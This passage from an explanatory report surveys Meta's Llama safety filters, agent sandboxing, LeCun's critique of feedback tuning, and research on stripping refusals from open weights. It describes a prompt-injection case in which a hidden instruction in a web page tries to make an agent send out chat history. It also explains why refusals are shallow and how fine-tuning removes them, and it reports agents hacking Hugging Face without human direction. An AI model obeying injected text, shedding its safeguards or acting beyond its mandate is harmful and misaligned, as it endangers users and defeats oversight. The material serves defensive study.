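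Meta combined its text and image filters in Llama Guard 4. Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* describes how it made the model from Llama 4 Scout. Each layer of Scout contains one sub-network that processes every token and sixteen others, of which a router picks some for each token. Meta deleted the router and the sixteen, kept the shared sub-network, and tuned the remaining model to classify text and images. The resulting model runs on a single graphics processor.

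The published scores for Llama Guard 4 look surprisingly low. NVIDIA, which reproduces Meta's figures, reports that the model had a recall of 69% for unsafe answers in English and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Recall was 43% in the seven other languages, 41% for prompts with one image and 61% for prompts with several. Llama Guard 4 still beat its predecessors in English and on images, and roughly matched them in other languages.

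These figures imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 65% of unsafe English answers on the newer test, whereas Meta had reported 93.1% in 2024 for the same filter. The new figures weight every English category equally, so a rare, difficult category counts as much as a common, easy one, and the test examples may also have been harder. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test. Meta ran all of these tests itself, even those on other organisations' datasets, so they don't replace a deployer's trial on its own traffic.

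Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as designed for the Llama 4 models, though a deployer can put it in front of any chat model.

### Switching the filter on

Meta tested Llama Guard 3 together with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which had already been through safety training. The filter reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks. The table gives the change in each rate relative to the model without a filter:

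| Language | Violations: input filter | Violations: output filter | Violations: both | False refusals: input filter | False refusals: output filter | False refusals: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
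| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |

These are relative changes, so their effect depends on the starting rates. Suppose a model without a filter breaks the policy on 10% of adversarial English prompts and refuses 10% of borderline English prompts. With both filters on, the violation rate would fall to 1.4% and the false refusal rate would rise to about 20%. With only the output filter, the rates would be 2.5% and 12.5%.

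For many deployers, the output filter alone seems like the better choice. In English, it prevents almost as many violations as the input filter and adds about a quarter as many false refusals. This makes sense because a borderline question often sounds worse than the sensible answer it receives. For example, an input filter may flag Meta's test question about stealing the spotlight from a friend, but the output filter won't flag an answer about planning a better party. Adding the input filter prevents some of the remaining violations but also adds many false refusals.

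Outside English, the filters prevented fewer violations and caused fewer false refusals. In Italian, both filters together removed only about half of the violations.

A deployer can also enable the filter for some categories and not others. In English, the two filters together eliminated violations in defamation, elections, intellectual property, non-violent crime and sexual content. The reduction was about 60% for privacy, child sexual exploitation and self-harm, and zero for indiscriminate weapons. Because Meta reports only relative changes, the zero could mean either that the filters missed the violations or that there were hardly any to begin with.

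### Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Unlike Llama Guard, which screens for harmful content, Prompt Guard screens for attacks on the model itself. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and prompt injections hidden in outside text. The classifier has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3, so it can check text quickly and with little compute.

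In Meta's first tests, Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks unlike those in its training data and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It also caught 71.4% of a separate set of indirect injections. Nine months later, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested it again in *LlamaFirewall* and found that it caught 21.2% of English jailbreaks when it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. This result is more relevant to most deployers because a busy service can't tolerate many false alarms.

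The original Prompt Guard tried to recognise any attempt to redirect a model, which is hard to do without knowing what the user wants. An instruction to send an email may be an attack in one application and a normal request in another. For Prompt Guard 2, Meta's researchers narrowed the target to explicit jailbreak techniques and added more varied training data. On the same test, again with 1% false alarms, the new version caught 97.5% of attacks. A smaller version with 22 million parameters caught 88.7% and took about a fifth of the time. Meta used its own private test, although the researchers drew its examples from datasets they had not used for training.

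Meta still documented Prompt Guard 2 in August 2026, alongside its Muse models. The filter reads at most 512 tokens at once, so deployers have to split longer texts and check the pieces separately. Hugging Face lists about 4.5 million downloads of the original version, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, but that figure doesn't measure how many deployers run the filter.

### Code Shield

Code Shield checks code that a model has written before anyone uses it. It uses static analysis rather than a language model, comparing the code with rules that describe known weaknesses. One such weakness is a database query built by pasting a user's input directly into a command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. If Code Shield finds this in a coding agent's work, the software can reject the code and have the agent try again.

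According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, Code Shield covers more than 50 types of weakness in seven programming languages. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds and is enough for around 90% of cases at Meta. The rest go to a slower scan that takes about 300 milliseconds. On hand-labelled code samples, 96% of its warnings were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code. It is particularly likely to miss weaknesses that depend on context.

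### CyberSecEval

CyberSecEval tests models rather than filtering their output. A developer runs it before release to measure how often a model suggests insecure code or helps with attacks. Meta's first results, in 2023, showed that both were problems. Later versions added tests for prompt injection, finding vulnerabilities and persuading people to fall for personalised scams. In Meta's tests of Llama 3.1, 21.7% of prompt injections succeeded against the largest model, and larger models produced insecure code more often than smaller ones. In simulated ransomware attacks, the models could scan a network but never broke in.

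### LlamaFirewall

An agent that browses the web and uses tools gives an attacker many more chances than a chatbot does. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025 and uses in its own products, combines several checks, including Prompt Guard 2 and Code Shield, and lets developers add their own rules. Its experimental AlignmentCheck component uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.

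Suppose an agent planning a holiday reads a travel review in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send out the user's chat history. Prompt Guard scans the page, and if it detects an attack, the software drops the page. If Prompt Guard misses the attack and the agent begins to summarise the user's conversations, AlignmentCheck should flag this as unrelated to the holiday, and the software stops the agent before it sends anything.

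Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the combination on AgentDojo, an outside benchmark of 97 tasks with attacks built in:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and agents completed almost as many tasks with it as without it. AlignmentCheck stopped many more attacks, but it was slow and interrupted some legitimate work. With both in place, agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than with no protection.

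The researchers tested the filters on recorded runs of ten models, not on live agents, and checked whether the filters would have raised an alarm. The recorded attacks were all of one type, and the attackers could not adapt to the filters. A determined attacker would adapt, so attacks could succeed considerably more often in practice.

### Meta's own safeguards for Muse

When Meta hosts the model, it can do much more than filter text. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email, manage a calendar, write code and work unattended. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes how Meta assumed the agent might be under attack and designed it to limit the damage.

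Each user gets a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud. The agent, its tools and the user's working files run inside an isolated compartment on that computer, and even full control of the compartment doesn't give the agent control of the machine. Meta keeps security services outside the compartment because the agent handles untrusted web pages and messages inside it. The agent never sees the user's real passwords or access keys. Everything it does in the outside world goes through a checkpoint called Sentinel, which it can't override.

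Muse also has filters much like Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. Separate models and classifiers check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and the most serious kinds of misuse. They also run outside the agent's compartment, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't simply turn them off.

Meta also trained the model to recognise prompt injection, but Sheasha says Muse will still make mistakes. To find the remaining weaknesses, Meta opened its bug bounty programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000 overall and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

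A company that builds an agent on a downloaded Llama model can install LlamaFirewall to get comparable checks on text and code. It would have to build the other protections itself, including the isolated computer, the separate storage for passwords and the checkpoint for outside actions. A filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, whereas these protections can work even if the attack goes unnoticed. For example, an agent can't reveal a password it has never seen.

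Meta's risk assessments increasingly depend on such protections. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, without safeguards, Meta could not rule out Muse Wonder, its more advanced proprietary model, reaching the high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. If some of those safeguards are outside the weights, the lower rating would not apply to a copy of the model that ran without them.

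## Yann LeCun's case against feedback tuning

While Meta built Llama 2-Chat, moved to DPO and published Llama Guard, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued publicly that training on human feedback would never make a language model controllable. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind all these models.

LeCun did not co-write the Llama 2 paper. His lecture slides credit the early Llama models to FAIR, the research lab he helped start at Meta around 2014, but his own research was on systems that learn from images and video. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* includes his March 2024 answer to a question from Fridman, a podcaster, about future Llama models. LeCun hoped that later generations would be able to plan, but he didn't know when his research would be used in them.

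### His statements from 2023 to 2025

On 13 February 2023, eleven days before Meta released Llama 1, LeCun posted a list of his views on auto-regressive language models. These models, which include Llama, write one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. He wrote that they make things up, and that human feedback can mitigate this but not fix it. He expected better systems that would be factual, non-toxic and controllable, but thought they would work on different principles.

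Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the AI Genius Who is Obsessed with LLMs* quotes a LeCun tweet from around that time: "RLHF is even more inefficient on trolls than it is on auto-regressive LLMs." This was a joke about his online critics, and "inefficient" doesn't mean "useless". In the Fridman interview, he said more precisely that reinforcement learning needs too many trials and that developers should use it as little as possible.

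LeCun made his fuller argument in lectures. Demin's notes, *Objective-Driven AI*, summarise a keynote at MIT with slides dated 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2. The notes contain the formula that LeCun was still using two years later.

The best record of LeCun's case is *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slide deck for his Harvard lecture of 28 March 2024, three weeks before the release of Llama 3. He presents Llama 2 as free, open and available for commercial use, and two slides later writes that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". He argues that nobody can make them factual or non-toxic, that they are not controllable, and that the problem is not fixable without a major redesign. Elsewhere in the deck, he recommends the same models for drafting text and helping with code. He wants to replace them with systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning."

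He repeated that phrase in Paris in February 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes the passage, in which he adds that fine-tuning "is the case for LLMs". On 10 September 2025 he gave a seminar at New York University, where he is a professor. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that he again called the models doomed and uncontrollable in his slides. The slide with the formula included the words "assuming independence of errors", which were missing from the Harvard version.

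### The compounding formula

LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. Each time the model picks a token, there is some probability $e$ that the choice takes it outside that part. If $e$ is the same for every token and doesn't depend on earlier errors, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

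| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

With an error rate $e$ of 1% per token, about a third of 100-token answers contain no errors, but hardly any 500-token answers do. Training can reduce $e$, as LeCun acknowledged on Twitter. But reducing it tenfold only allows answers ten times as long at the same reliability, so a long enough answer will still almost certainly go wrong.

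In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun also says that people tend to ask similar questions, so a developer can collect data on perhaps 80% of them and tune the model to answer those well. He says the remaining prompts are too numerous for any training set to cover, so an attacker can break the model by finding a prompt unlike those it was trained on.

He concludes that tuning cannot give control. The two parts of his argument are separate, so a fault in the formula doesn't undermine the claim about prompts.

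### Are the errors independent?

LeCun told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption". Without it, the exact expression is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

where $e_t$ is the chance of going wrong at token $t$, given that the answer has been fine up to that point. LeCun's formula follows if all these chances are equal, but in real text they differ enormously. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", nearly all the risk lies in the last word. Suppose a 500-token answer contains five such decisions, each with a 1% risk, and the other tokens carry no risk. The answer is then correct 95% of the time, compared with 0.7% under LeCun's formula.

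The risk can also shrink as an answer goes on. If it were 1% at the first token and fell with the square of the position (0.25% at the second, 0.11% at the third), the chance of a correct answer would never drop below 98%, however long the answer became. A small risk per token makes failure inevitable if it stays above some minimum throughout the answer, but not if it falls this quickly.

Much of the safety risk probably comes early in a response, because a model that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. But some of Meta's results fit LeCun's argument that errors accumulate token by token. Falcon's very short answers seldom violated the policy, and every model in the Llama 2 comparison had more violations in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones. The multi-turn result is weak evidence, though, because longer conversations also give users more chances to steer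 the model.

### Can a model recover from a mistake?

The formula also treats every mistake as unrecoverable. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a reply on LessWrong, describes how the model computes each token from the preceding text alone. A mistake therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Human-written text rarely shows a language model's typical mistakes followed by corrections, so pretraining may not teach the model to recover from them.

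Training on the model's own answers, as in RLHF and Llama 4's online reinforcement learning, helps fill this gap. Developers have also trained models to work through a problem at length, check the steps and try another approach if one fails. Working longer often makes the final answer more accurate, whereas the formula predicts lower accuracy.

However, self-correction does less for safety than for accuracy. If a model writes out instructions for a weapon and then apologises, the user still has the instructions. An agent that deletes files may not be able to restore them. LeCun made a similar point in a 2026 interview, citing coding agents that had erased hard drives by mistake, according to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM* on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. His assumption that errors are permanent is therefore more plausible for harmful actions than for wrong facts. A developer can reduce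 the problem with an output filter, which checks an answer or action before it takes effect.

The rise in capabilities since 2024 is the strongest evidence against the formula as a forecast. LeCun said in his Harvard slides that auto-regressive models were not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. After leaving Meta, he told Wired that they were "becoming really good at generating code", according to The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Writing working software requires considerable reasoning and often the use of tools.

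In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face without human direction. An attack like this takes many steps, and models that made an unrecoverable error every hundred tokens could hardly have completed them. But the incident supports LeCun's claim that these models are hard to control, because nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

### How large is the long tail?

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens, while Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but gibberish can also get past a model's safety training. LeCun mentioned attackers who had done this by adding a random-looking string of characters to the prompt. He also said that a model could answer a question correctly and then produce nonsense when someone translated a few of the question's words into another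 language.

Llama 2-Chat declined most adversarial prompts in tests written after its training data, so it must have learned something more general than a list of forbidden questions. This is evidence against LeCun's claim that a model tuned with feedback becomes "a giant lookup table".

Llama 2-Chat's training also generalized less well than Meta wanted. Safety training in English didn't carry over well to other languages, and the model reacted to the word "kill" even in questions about video games. In both cases it failed on inputs unlike its training data, which is the weakness LeCun described.

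Whether these gaps matter depends on who is writing the prompts. Ordinary users mostly ask common questions, so a low average violation rate protects them fairly well. An attacker looks for the exceptions. If a fraction $p$ of the prompts an attacker tries will succeed, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This is nearly the same formula as LeCun's, but independence is more realistic here because the attacker can make each attempt quite different. If only one prompt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker has a 63% chance of success after 10,000 attempts and a 99% chance after 50,000. Software can generate and submit that many, and nobody can block an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

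Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2-Chat is also good support for the claim that tuning cannot guarantee control, since tuning made violating prompts harder to find but didn't eliminate them. This evidence doesn't depend on the compounding formula.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's alternative is a system that works out the consequences of an action before taking it. He calls this objective-driven AI. It has four main parts:

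- Perception turns what the system observes into an internal representation of the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts how that state would change after a given action.
- A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal.
- Guardrail objectives add a cost to predicted states that are unsafe.

The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. LeCun's slides show this as a diagram, which can be written as

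$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{T-1}} \; C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken there, $f$ the world model, and $C_{\text{task}}$ and $C_{\text{guard}}$ the task and guardrail costs. The guardrail costs apply to every predicted state, so a plan that passes through a dangerous step is penalized even if its result is harmless. Engineers already use this approach, called model predictive control, to steer machines.

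Suppose someone asks such a system to free up space on a laptop. Deleting the photo library would free all the space requested, so its task cost is 0, but losing the photos has a guardrail cost of 100. Deleting temporary files would free slightly less space, so its task cost is 10, and it has no guardrail cost. The system deletes the temporary files because that option has the lower total cost, 10 rather than 100.

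The example also shows how the design can fail. If the world model wrongly predicts that the photos have a backup, deleting them adds no cost, so the system deletes them. The system also deletes them if the designer set the guardrail cost at 5, because the total is then lower than 10. Guardrail objectives can be outweighed even if they are immutable, as LeCun calls them. To prevent this, a designer would have to set the cost so high that no benefit could outweigh it, or rule out unsafe plans altogether.

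According to 鉅亨網, LeCun acknowledges that the cost function may be badly designed and the world model inaccurate. He argues that engineers could find and correct these faults, whereas a language model's errors are much harder to trace.

LeCun told Fridman that a reward model is very similar to the objective he wants to use for planning. Meta used its reward models mainly in training. LeCun thinks it would be more efficient to use them to find a good answer each time someone asks a question. One way is to sample many answers to every question and keep the best, but he considers this very wasteful. He would instead have the system improve an abstract representation of the answer step by step and turn it into words only at the end.

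Llama Guard, like LeCun's guardrails, works while the system is in use, but it classifies finished text and can't help the model find a better answer.

| | Preference training | Llama Guard | Guardrail objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | before release | before or after each answer | while the system plans |
| What it judges | pairs of answers | the text of a prompt or answer | predicted results of a plan |
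| Response to a bad result | makes it less likely in future | deployer's software can block it | system looks for another plan |
| Main weakness | unfamiliar prompts | violations it doesn't recognise | wrong costs or wrong predictions |

For a robot, a designer could write some guardrails by hand, such as a maximum speed near people. A formula for hate speech or dangerous medical advice is much harder to write. The system would probably have to learn to recognize them from human judgements, as Meta's safety reward model did, and that model missed many unsafe answers. A guardrail built this way would have the same long tail of cases that its training data doesn't cover, and a system that searches for answers that best satisfy its objectives may well find ones the guardrail wrongly approves.

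LeCun's design also keeps an auto-regressive model to turn a plan into text. He told Fridman that this model could be very simple, but it could still choose wrong words.

In March 2024 LeCun listed planning with an inaccurate world model and learning the cost functions among the unsolved problems. His team has since made progress on planning. *V-JEPA 2* (June 2025), whose summary Language Log quotes, describes a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the system could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories it had not been trained in. The result shows that a learned world model can guide actions, but it doesn't test whether guardrail objectives would prevent harm in an open-ended conversation.

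### Leaving Meta

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang and others then took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July Meta named Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, as the lab's chief scientist, and LeCun kept his title.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows* (2026) summarises his account in the Financial Times. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, supported his research, but that staying had become politically difficult and that the people hired for the superintelligence work were entirely focused on language models. He didn't explicitly give this as his reason for leaving.

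He has since repeated his main argument with more emphasis on agents. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. 鉅亨網 quotes him as saying that language models are inherently unsafe and that he doesn't think they can become reliable. The article also describes RLHF as a soft constraint added afterwards that makes dangerous output less likely but still possible, although this may be the outlet's paraphrase.

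Yet he considers the fear of these models exaggerated. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that in September he questioned whether they could endanger humanity, given how limited he thinks they are. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports that in November he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of exaggerating the dangers to get open models banned.

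LeCun's comments on the Hugging Face attack seem to conflict with his claim that language models are not controllable. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do". LeCun blamed OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and called such incidents preventable.

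LeCun could hold both views if he means that engineers can contain a model whose behaviour they can't guarantee. But his 2024 slides proposed solving the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, by trial and error in sandboxed systems. That method is less reassuring if a leading company's sandboxes fail to contain its models. The planning systems he proposes would also need sound sandboxes during testing.

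### Do the Llama results contradict him?

Whether Meta's practice contradicts LeCun depends on which claim he is making.

LeCun accepted in 2023 that human feedback could mitigate language models' faults, so the Llama results don't refute him. Tuning almost eliminated Llama 2's toxic output on the ToxiGen benchmark, and red-teamers found violations less often after it. When Fridman asked him why RLHF had transformed language models, LeCun replied that human feedback had made the difference and that reinforcement learning was only one way to use it. Developers could also train directly on answers that people had written. Meta's later switch from PPO to DPO fits this view, since DPO keeps the human judgements and drops the reinforcement learning.

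LeCun went further in his Harvard slide, where he wrote that the models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." The ToxiGen result counts against him if "non-toxic" means rarely toxic in ordinary use, but no benchmark could refute him if it means never toxic.

Meta's researchers largely accept LeCun's claim that tuning cannot guarantee control. Touvron and colleagues called safety "inherently a long-tail problem", using the same expression as LeCun for rare cases that training struggles to cover. They responded by adding preference training on adversarial prompts, while LeCun argued for building a different kind of system. Meta's later work also allows for tuning to fail sometimes. Llama Guard would be unnecessary if training could prevent every violation, and Meta designed the Muse agent's isolated computer to limit the damage if an attacker gains control of the agent.

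Meta and LeCun disagree mainly about what to do with an unreliable model. Meta aims to make failures rare and to catch some of the rest with other safeguards, which is useful to companies that want a chatbot now. LeCun wants a system whose design rules out certain failures, but nobody has shown that this works for conversation. He does not oppose fine-tuning in general. In his Harvard slides, he proposes that linguistic and cultural groups tune shared models to suit their interests, with common guardrail objectives for safety.

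The Llama results are least informative about whether feedback tuning will work for much more capable systems. LeCun expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence, so in his view the question hardly applies to them. If he is wrong about their limits, his doubts about control become more serious, because the same imperfect method would have to restrain a more capable model. Meta's comparisons of model sizes don't settle the question. Larger Llama 3 models handled borderline prompts better, but the largest one complied with more requests to run malicious code.

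## Why safety training can be removed from open weights

LeCun's objections mostly concern models that run as released, but anyone who downloads a model can also change it. Removing safety training means altering the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. A jailbreak uses a crafted prompt and doesn't change the weights, so a company that hosts the model can block the prompt or retrain the model. Leaving out a filter such as Llama Guard doesn't change the weights either, so the model still refuses whatever Meta trained it to refuse.

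Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly undone the refusals of Llama models by training them further.

### What the argument assumes

Anyone who downloads a Llama model can change the weights that produce its refusals and can choose not to run the filter, so neither of Meta's two safeguards can stop someone determined to get harmful answers.

People who run an open-weight model themselves can switch off its filters, but most people who use one through a hosting company never handle the weights, and the company can run a filter that its customers can't switch off. Similarly, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) argues that filters such as Llama Guard remain useful in deployment but can't prevent changes to the weights.

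Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, since they are numbers in a file. But careless changes would wreck the model, and anyone who could afford to pretrain a comparable model wouldn't need Llama. Removing safety training matters if it is much cheaper than pretraining, leaves the model capable, and exposes harmful abilities that the refusals had blocked. Researchers who want lasting safeguards have tried to make removal expensive or to limit the model's harmful abilities.

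### Refusals in the first few tokens

Safety training is easy to remove partly because it changes so little. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then tested the pretrained version, which had received no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers start with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The pretrained model had already learned that in ordinary text a refusal is usually followed by more refusal. Training could therefore make a model appear safe by changing little more than its opening words.

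To test this, the researchers compared the probabilities that the chat model and the pretrained model gave to each token in harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat model was very unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but given the start of one, it would continue much as the pretrained model would.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of two factors:

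$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the pretrained model has a 0.9 chance of producing the first token and a 0.5 chance of producing the rest after it, so the full answer has a probability of 0.45. Safety training could cut this to 0.0005 by lowering only the first probability, to 0.001. But anything that restored the first probability would bring back the full 0.45. If training had also lowered the second probability to 0.01, restoring the first would give only 0.009.

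Qi and colleagues explain why the usual training methods have little effect beyond the opening of a response. Annotators write refusals that refuse from the first word, and they don't naturally write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalise later in the response. DPO has the same problem because its loss depends on the total log-probability of each answer, and a steep fall over the first few tokens can supply most of the difference needed to lower the loss.

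The researchers found that further training also changes these opening tokens the most. This helps explain why refusals disappear so quickly and can do so by accident. After Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it instead to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. Google's Gemma barely changed in the same tests. A company that adapts a model should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

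### Deeper refusals

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer. They wrote 256 examples that combined a harmful request, part of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long, and they left it out in about half of the training cases. To keep the model helpful, they mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's answers.

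The retrained Llama 2 model differed from the pretrained one much further into harmful answers than the original chat model did. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the retrained model went on to give harmful content in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the original chat model. Retraining also reduced the rate of harmful answers to software-generated adversarial prompts from 36.5% to 18.4%. Helpfulness dropped slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

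These gains are mostly in resistance to jailbreaks. The retrained model kept more of its safety training when people adapted it for ordinary purposes, but people could still deliberately remove that training, though sometimes less completely.

The team also designed a loss for fine-tuning that penalises large changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens of a response. With it, the rate of harmful answers stayed below 11% in every attack they tried, and the models learned ordinary tasks almost as well as before. This could protect a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses the loss, but it doesn't protect open weights, because anyone who downloads them can use a different loss.

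Later work has followed both lines. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models. Its measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 between tokens 20 and 100. This made the models more robust to answers that start badly, but that again does not measure how easily the safety training can be removed.

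*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the view that safety training is shallow. It found that inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn revealed a strong internal signal of harm, even well into an answer. The signal grew clearer as the harmful text went on, so a model may detect that its answer is harmful and still continue. A deployer could use this signal to stop the answer, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out this check too.

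### Training against removal

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) calls a safeguard durable if it is impossible or significantly harder to remove by changing the weights. It compares durability claims to the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means only that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

The best-known attempt to build a durable safeguard into a Llama model is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. They first used an existing kind of technique to suppress knowledge of a dangerous subject. Then they repeatedly simulated attempts to undo this and adjusted the weights so that the attempts would fail. The training minimises

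$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attempt at removal. The first term is small if the altered model is still ignorant of the dangerous subject. The second keeps the released model good at everything else, partly by holding its internal states on harmless text close to what they were before. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance.

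When $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ simply maximised the simulated attacker's loss, the attack failed at first but quickly recovered. Training the model instead to stay as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, whatever the attacker did, blocked the simulated attack throughout.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less sensitive science, on which guessing scores 25%. They averaged the results over as many as 26 attempts at removal. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge:

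| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before removal attempts | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU's protection largely disappeared, while TAR's seemed to hold. However, TAR lowered scores on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

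TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals, the main product of Meta's safety training. For this test, it used the DPO loss as its safety term. After removal attempts, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model, and conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

The stronger results on knowledge did not hold up when Qi, Wei and their co-authors reran three of the original tests with the original code. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that the attack failed completely in two of these tests and recovered part of the biosecurity knowledge in the third. The new team ran each test five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. The reported scores fell within the range of the five runs, but the best run in each test scored above 60%, close to the original Llama 3 model.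 An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so an average over many attempts overstates the protection.

Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a method that pushes a Llama 2 chat model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. In some reruns, the protected model was about as harmful as an unprotected one.

They also questioned whether either method removes the abilities it suppresses, since those abilities largely returned after training on unrelated, harmless material that could not have retaught them. An early version of the TAR model scored above 45% on the biosecurity questions without further training when the researchers changed the prompt format and read its full answers. The later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

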